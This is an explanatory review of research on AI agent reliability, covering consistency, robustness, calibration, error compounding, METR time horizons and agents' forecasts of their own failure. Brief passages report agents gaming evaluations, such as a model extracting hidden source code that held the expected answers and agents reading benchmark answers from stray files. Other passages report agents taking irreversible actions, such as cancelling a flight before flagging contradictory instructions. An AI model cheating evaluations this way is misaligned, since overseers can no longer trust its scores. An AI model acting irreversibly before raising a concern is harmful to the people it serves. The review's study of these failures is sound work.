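GPT-5.5 scored 0.936 for compliance and 0.400 for harm on τ-bench. If it had 78 trials, it broke a rule in five, with an average severity of 0.6. That average is only possible if one or two of the violations were of the highest severity. Claude 3 Haiku's scores imply 50 trials with a violation, 20 to 30 of them of the highest severity, so severe violations have become much rarer. The most common type of violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

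The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the risk from an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. A smaller example is GPT-5.5, whose safety score of 0.962 would have raised its overall score on τ-bench from 0.89 to 0.90 despite its one or two severe violations.

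### Success rose faster than reliability

The table compares three pairs of older and newer models on GAIA, with figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* and *Provider*. GPT-5.2 is the version without extended reasoning.

| Models | Success rate | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
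| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly twice as often as GPT-5.2, but outcome consistency hardly changed. Most of the rise in the overall score came from robustness. The score for tool faults rose from 0.62 to 1.00, and the score for reworded requests rose from 0.73 to 0.91.

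The raw gains are hard to compare because reliability scores span a narrower range than success rates. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even Claude 3 Haiku, which fails most tasks, scores 0.69. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. Across the three pairs, the failure rate fell by 44% to 61%, and the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by 18% to 38%. Reliability therefore improved more slowly, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

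Calibration improved in all three pairs, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.79 is what an agent with its success rate would get by always claiming 100% confidence. Its predecessor scored 0.63, clearly above the 0.47 it would have got that way. The newer model's discrimination also fell to 0.57, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers a person should check. GPT-5.5's calibration of 0.88 is well above its success rate, so its confidence carries information.

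On τ-bench, discrimination improved from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to judge there because the tasks are more structured and the simulated customer reacts to what the agent does.

Many agents also did worse when GPT-4o reworded the request. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 31% less often and Gemini 3.5 Flash 12% less often. Tool faults lowered most agents' success rates little or not at all, but that test was mild if only 2% of calls returned an error.

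### Is reliability separate from capability?

Someone could object that reliability doesn't need a separate measure, because a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and a confidence score of 100% would be accurate every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder. Until agents are perfect, two with the same success rate can differ greatly in how easy their failures are to study and avoid. In the blog post, they estimate that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach those rates.

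The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a high success rate raises the lowest possible score on some of the measures, even when the rate is well below 100%. An agent with an average success rate *a* has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, apart from sampling error. This minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

The study's own overall reliability score is also closely tied to success rate, with a correlation of 0.92 across the dashboard's 15 agents (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Most of this comes from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with success, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The high figure for predictability isn't surprising, because the Brier score tends to rise with success even when an agent's confidence is no more informative.

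A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, had asked the team to check whether its measures overlap in this way, since an average would then count the same property twice. The correlations suggest that the overall score largely restates the success rate on a narrower scale. Consistency, robustness and discrimination add more information beyond the success rate. Discrimination fell in all three pairs of models while success rose.

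The team also lists reasons why its predictions about the future could be wrong. If the trend in its early results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The team doesn't expect this, because it thinks going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### When consistency is unwanted

Consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one or get around an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues say users can leave out or give less weight to any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

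That answer works well for trajectory consistency, but outcome consistency has a problem even in routine office work. If a new model succeeds half the time on a task its predecessor always failed, the true outcome consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0, even though a user who can check the result and try again is better off. Some of the flat consistency scores may therefore come from models that have begun to solve harder tasks but can't yet do so every time. One would have to compare the two models task by task to distinguish this from a loss of consistency on tasks the older model could already do.

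### How far the results carry over

The study's two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the PREreview reviewer notes that neither tests specialised work in medicine, law or finance. The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark and plans to test others, including Claude Code and Codex, which could produce quite different results. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher temperatures some need to perform best.

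The GAIA scaffold had faults, which the team fixed for the final version. An agent could find the correct answers in a file stored beside the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and file paths revealed the benchmark's name. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers the success rate but raises outcome consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

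The reviewer also criticises the equal weights in the overall score. A small change in these weights can reverse a ranking. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness on GAIA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.72, 0.71 and 0.91. With equal weights, GPT-5.5 leads by 0.79 to 0.78. If consistency counts double, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about 0.77 to 0.74.

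The reviewer is also concerned that the confidence an agent reports can depend on how it is asked. The team replies that users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities, so asking the agent is the most practical option. The reviewer's other concern is that the safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a violation and how serious it is. The team leaves human validation to future work. GPT-5.5's τ-bench trials had only five violations, so one mistaken verdict would change the count by a fifth.

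## Reworded questions, changed surroundings and longer jobs

An agent that passes a task 20 times in a row has handled only one wording of one request, in identical surroundings each time. Its users will phrase the request differently, its tools will sometimes fail, and some of its jobs will be much longer than the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording alone made many agents fail more often, so a score on a fixed test may drop after even small changes to the test.

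### Easy questions in families of four

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The team, at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, published the results on 24 November.

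The benchmark tests models on single answers rather than as agents. Each model sees a question, sometimes with a picture, and replies once without tools, so that the results depend on the model and not on a scaffold.

The main measure, *family pass^4*, extends all-attempt success from a single task to a family. A model has to answer all four versions correctly on every run, so four runs of each version require 16 correct answers.

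The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one successful attempt per family. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

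The mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. If a model got 97% of answers right and its mistakes fell at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row 61% of the time, far below the measured 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. That is a bad sign for agents that operate a computer from screenshots, although the benchmark doesn't test them.

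The team looked for questions that models get wrong, so these rates don't describe easy questions in general. It started from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kinds. It then ran each question four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A question could start a family only if at least one model failed it at least once.

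Suppose a model sometimes fails one easy question in every 20 and never fails the other 19. The filter keeps only the one it sometimes fails. A model that falls short on 14% of the surviving families would then fall short on only 0.7% of families built from unfiltered questions. The filter also widens the gap between first-attempt success and family pass^4, since the model would have scored 100% on both measures for the discarded questions.

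### Rewording and tool faults together

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents while varying the number of trials, the wording of the request and the rate of tool faults. The result is a function that Gupta calls the *reliability surface*:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$$

This is the average probability that all *k* trials of a task succeed when the wording changes by ε and the tools fail at level λ. When ε and λ are both 0, it is ordinary pass^*k*.

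The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. There are two flights, priced at 500 and 300. A final-state check tests whether there is a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper one.

Light rewording used synonyms, changed the date format and reordered the conditions. Medium rewording also paraphrased the request and added irrelevant details and corrections. In the trials with faults, about 17.5% of tool calls went wrong. The agent might get a timeout, a refusal for sending too many requests, an incomplete or outdated answer, or data in a changed format.

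Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced both. Each ran in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reflects on its failures. With two trials of every combination, each model made 480 attempts.

Medium rewording cut Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. With both medium rewording and tool faults, Gemini's rate was 84.0%. Gupta describes the 96.9% as the rate without faults, but it corresponds to 155 successes in 160 trials, and Gemini had only 80 fault-free trials with the original wording. The baseline therefore seems to include trials with faults, so the fall to 84.0% may understate the combined effect.

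The test is also small. The drop from 96.9% to 88.1% comes from only 14 extra failures. Each model attempted each task eight times at each level of rewording, so two tasks that became impossible when reworded could account for the whole drop. Gupta advises readers to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the measured drops of about nine and 13 points don't support such a large reduction.

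In a separate test of individual faults, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 trials when the only fault was a timeout, and in 75 of 80 when it was a limit on the number of requests. Some agents abandoned the task when they reached the request limit, although waiting and trying again would have worked. The ReAct agent recovered from 38 of the 47 errors it encountered and the Reflexion agent from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

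### When the services behind an agent change

Gupta's changed data formats imitate environment drift. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran into real changes while testing models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. Three models on free plans reached their daily limits partway through a run. They had finished the short tasks but not the long ones, so their averages covered mostly easier work and were up to 15% too high. Two others, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, returned only "not found" errors throughout a run because the one hosting company the team had chosen for them lacked the capacity. OpenRouter's catalogue still listed both. The team switched to paid plans and to models with at least 14 hosts.

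Errors like these show up in the logs, but a change that leaves everything running is harder to notice. Some tasks in the same study require live web searches, and the right answer can change when a company updates a price. The team's checker accepts a range of values to allow for this, but Khanal and colleagues still warn that these results may not be reproducible later. Microsoft tested Claude Opus 4.6 on ThinkingBox twice, and the scores differed by nearly six points with no announced cause.

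A report should therefore give a score together with the test date and the versions of the model, scaffold and tasks used. Anyone who relies on the score also has to repeat the test. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 80% after an update to its model. Its owner runs 20 trials every week and investigates if four or more fail. Before the update, this rule raises a false alarm in 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. After the update, it has a 59% chance of detecting the drop in the first week and an 83% chance within two weeks. If the owner ran the same test once a month, it could take two months to reach an 83% chance of detection.

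Running the same tasks in a frozen copy of the environment also helps explain why an agent has got worse. If it gets worse only in the live version, a website or tool has probably changed. If it gets worse in both, the model or scaffold is a more likely cause. A weekly test on old tasks can't detect a change in what customers ask for, so the owner has to add recent requests occasionally.

### How errors add up over many steps

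A longer job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability *s*, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes the job with probability $s^n$, the same calculation as for all-attempt success. With 99% success on each step, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
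| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The rule underestimates the success rate when the agent can repair its mistakes. If the agent fixes a share *r* of them, the chance that a step ruins the job falls from $1-s$ to $(1-s)(1-r)$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten mistakes completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and never fixes a mistake.

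Some mistakes can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. A wrong search among the other 96 would have done little harm, so giving all 98 actions equal weight would produce a poor estimate of the risk. Repeated failures can also inflate the number of steps, stretching a task of 20 operations to 80.

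The rule can also be too optimistic, because one mistake can lead to others. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models that answered without first reasoning made more errors per step after earlier errors. Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at turn 100 when it reasoned before answering.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this by having agents follow a chain of items. Each item reveals only the next one, so the agent can't plan the route in advance. The paper tested nine models, all small or old by current standards. The table shows how often four of them reached the end of the chain.

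| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

A constant error rate can't explain these results. Qwen2.5-72B completed eight steps 87% of the time, so at a constant rate it would have completed 16 about 75% of the time ($0.87^2$), but it managed only 13%. Judging by the percentages, each entry probably covers about 15 trials, so successes would have fallen from 13 to two, too large a drop to be luck. Across the study's longer trials, accuracy on each step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after their first error.

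Mittal tested whether success falls on longer jobs because the record of earlier steps grows, giving the model more text to read at every turn. Shortening the record on three other types of task, while keeping the number of operations the same, made success fall faster with length, presumably because the agent lost information it needed. Long records can also do harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites research on web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history of other interactions.

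### Tasks that take minutes and tasks that take hours

After fixing the hosting problems, Khanal and colleagues ran 23,392 trials to see how success rates change with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten models with publicly available weights attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. The table gives results with the ReAct scaffold for six models, along with the average for all ten.

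| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Average of ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

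Results on short tasks poorly predicted results on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest.

The effect of task length varied with the type of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for partly completed tasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. People spend much of their time on document tasks reading, which a model does in one step.

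Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the compounding rule predicts. They count a task in the second column as two short tasks and a task in the third column as four. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts a 33% success rate in the third column, but the measured rate was 22%. Across all ten models, however, the predicted averages for the two columns are 62% and 46%, close to the measured 60% and 51%. DeepSeek V3 did better than predicted, with 85% against 74%.

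They attribute the faster fall to correlated errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. For a given average error rate, however, correlation makes complete success more likely. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its runs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if errors were independent, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. Correlation lowers the completion rate only if early mistakes raise the total number of mistakes, as they seem to have done in Mittal's chain task.

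Khanal and colleagues also report that the best models' results varied much more on long tasks than on short ones, while the weakest models' results varied less. They interpret high variation as a sign of capability, but most of the pattern follows from the average pass rates alone. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and it is largest at 50%. GLM-4.5 Air's pass rate fell from 90.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 72.7% on the two longer ones, which should multiply the variance by 2.35, and the measured figure was 2.37. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, further from 50%, so its variance shrank.

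To detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently, Khanal and colleagues measured how varied the agent's tool calls were over a sliding window of five steps. At the threshold they chose, an agent triggers an alarm only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. DeepSeek V3 did so in 19% of its trials on the longest tasks, even though it was one of the best models tested. The team suggests that strong models try ambitious plans that sometimes spiral out of control. But the measure may simply be detecting varied work. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes a result would also trigger the alarm, while one that kept repeating the same call never would.

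The team's second scaffold gave agents a notepad to record what they learned. It produced no clear gain for any model on long tasks, and six models did worse. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The software added the notes to the prompt at every step, and each trial had a limit of 120,000 input tokens, so the notes may have used up tokens the agents needed for the task.

Splitting a long job into short ones helps when something checks each part before the next one starts. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting, which they say could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieved on short tasks, but they overlook that every part has to succeed. If a job splits into four independent parts with a 92.9% success rate each, the agent completes all four only 74% of the time. With a perfect check and one retry for each failed part, it would complete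 the whole job 98% of the time.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes an agent's results on tasks of different lengths as a single number, the *50% time horizon*. This is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the agent's speed.

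To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs the agent about six times on each task. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

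$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which it gives 80%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A manager who wants the agent to succeed four times out of five therefore has to give it jobs much shorter than the 50% horizon.

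If the agent had a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure is shorter partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

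Many uses need a success rate above 80%. Extending GPT-5's curve far beyond the evidence gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if horizons double every seven months, the best agents would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in 14 months.

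Horizons have grown quickly since then, and the estimates have become less precise. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained too few tasks that the model couldn't do. By May, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

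METR added much longer tasks for its 20 November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon would be about seven to ten hours.

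The estimates also depend on the version of the test. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimates for models it had already tested changed by between −57% and +55%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

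METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score the results, but ordinary work often lacks these properties. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected from METR's results with figures for research work inside OpenAI and Google. The projections were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. The comparison is rough because it converts scores on a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons. In a more direct test, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

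## Can an agent predict its own failure before it acts?

An agent that fails one job in four is much easier to use if it can predict which jobs it will fail. Its owner can then give those jobs to a person before the agent has changed anything. A later warning may not come in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on requests that an agent should question or refuse. In one, a customer asked to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

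### How to test a forecast

A researcher tests a forecast by asking the agent, before it changes anything, to estimate its probability of success, then running several trials of the task and comparing the estimate with the share of trials that succeed. The agent may read files or records before giving its estimate, because reading doesn't change them.

A single trial is a poor test. An agent that forecasts 80% and then fails may have been right, since it expected to fail one time in five. If the forecast is *c* and the true per-task success rate is *p*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the success rate observed in *n* trials is

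$$(c-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The first term is the forecast's real error, and the second comes from chance. For *p* = 0.7, the second term is 0.21 with one trial and 0.007 with 32 trials.

Luck also limits the discrimination score, which measures how well forecasts rank successes above failures. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half its tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, and it forecasts those chances exactly. With one trial per task, its expected discrimination score is only 0.80, even though no forecast made before the run could be better.

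### Forecasts from the task description

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) came close to this procedure, with 32 trials of every task. It tested GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and two small models on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone. All three were overconfident, the weakest model most of all.

| Model | Success rate, easier tasks | Forecast too high by | Success rate, harder tasks | Forecast too high by |
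|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 trials, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. One failure would have been consistent with Qwen3.5-9B's forecast, because an agent with an 88% success rate fails 12% of the time, but 32 failures in 32 trials clearly were not.

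The forecasts seem to reflect the task more than the model attempting it. On the easier tasks, the three models forecast average success rates of about 86%, 77% and 80%, a range of nine points, while their actual success rates differed by up to 31 points.

Newer models show a similar pattern when they forecast how long a task will take. In *AgentTime* (2026), the median forecast was 15 minutes for each of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their median running times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes, respectively. Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to actual times, so the models had some idea of which tasks were longer, but Sol overestimated by a factor of about three on short and long tasks alike.

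In *Blind Spots*, the models predicted their own success less accurately than a constant forecast would have. On the easier tasks, the average squared error of their forecasts was 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Always forecasting each model's average success rate would have given errors of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. The models' forecasts may still have ranked the tasks usefully, because forecasts that are much too high have a large squared error even when they rank the tasks well.

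In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models made better forecasts only within the Claude family. The team turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

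### Does starting the work improve the forecast?

An agent learns more about a task once it starts, so its forecasts should improve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one agent wrote a fix, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. One of these agents could read the code before any work began, and another saw the finished fix.

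| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than after it, but the differences could be due to chance. The 95% range for GPT-5.2-Codex was 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. There is no sign that seeing the fix helped. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

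Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible fix makes the estimating agent less critical. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal setting that the agent couldn't look up. After seeing the fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

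The team also asked for estimates partway through the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed runs, so the drop was of little use for deciding when to stop.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence on SWE-bench Verified, where every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. The results may differ because they asked the working agent itself for its confidence after each tool call, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent. Discrimination improved significantly from start to end for only four of the ten models Barkan and colleagues tested.

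*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on household tasks in a simulated home and found that their forecasts did improve as they worked. Mistakes may be easier to notice in this setting, since a dropped key is visible in the next image, while a faulty fix can look like a good one. Even so, the models increasingly overestimated how much of the task they had completed.

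### Choosing a threshold

An owner can use forecasts by handing a person every task whose forecast chance of success is below some threshold. *Coverage* is the share of tasks the agent keeps. A *needless handover* is a task handed to a person that the agent would have completed successfully.

Suppose an agent makes forecasts for 100 tasks, and we also know what would happen if it attempted all of them.

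| Forecast | Tasks | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 85% | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 13 |

If the agent hands over every task with a forecast below 80%, it keeps 60 tasks and fails seven of them. Its failure rate falls from 27% to about 12%, but it would have succeeded at 20 of the 40 tasks it hands over. The next table compares this rule with others. In the last column, each handover adds one penalty point and each failure adds five.

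| Rule | Coverage | Failures | Failure rate | Needless handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 27 | 27% | 0 | 135 |
| Hand over below 60% | 80% | 14 | 17.5% | 7 | 90 |
| Hand over below 80% | 60% | 7 | 11.7% | 20 | 75 |
| Hand over below 90% | 30% | 2 | 6.7% | 45 | 80 |
| Hand over everything | 0% | 0 | – | 73 | 100 |

The best threshold depends on the costs. If a failure costs *F* and a handover costs *H*, keeping a task with success probability *p* has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. The agent should therefore keep the task only if

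$$p > 1 - \frac{H}{F}$$

The threshold is 80% when a failure costs five times as much as a handover, and 99% when it costs 100 times as much.

Overconfidence makes a threshold too lenient. If every forecast were 15 points higher, up to a maximum of 100%, the tasks now at 70% would move to 85%. The agent would keep them, and its failures would rise from 7 to 14. Raising the threshold to 95% would fix this, because the order of the tasks would be the same. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. If the forecasts contained no information, any 60 tasks the agent kept would include about 16 failures.

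In normal use, nobody sees how the agent would have done on the tasks it handed over, so the owner can't count needless handovers. The owner could estimate their number by letting the agent attempt a random sample of those tasks in a copy of the system.

### Acting on the evidence

A good forecast helps only if someone acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their own forecasts by offering each model a series of nine contracts to solve Python problems. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, so a model should have accepted a contract whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Each model could solve about half the problems, so accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average.

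The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though it got no better at ranking the problems. The models chose fairly sensibly given their own forecasts, and they lost money mainly because those forecasts were too high.

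Agents do much worse when they have to decide partway through a longer job. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving a process. Before analysing measurements of a product, for example, an engineer has to check that the gauge is accurate enough. If it isn't, the later results are invalid even when the arithmetic is correct.

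The agent should proceed with the planned analysis in 48 tasks, switch to a different one in 18, and stop in 31. Many decisions appear in two versions with different data, one in which the agent should continue and one in which it shouldn't. Across 13 models, agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% when they should have stopped or switched.

Each agent attempted every task three times. On the 18 tasks that called for a diversion, 11 of the 13 agents never made every decision correctly on all three attempts at the same task. The best agent did so on two tasks. The 13 agents made 234 first attempts at these tasks and followed the correct route in six. In 216 of them, the agents calculated how well a factory process could meet its specifications after their own checks had shown that the process was unstable, which makes that calculation invalid.

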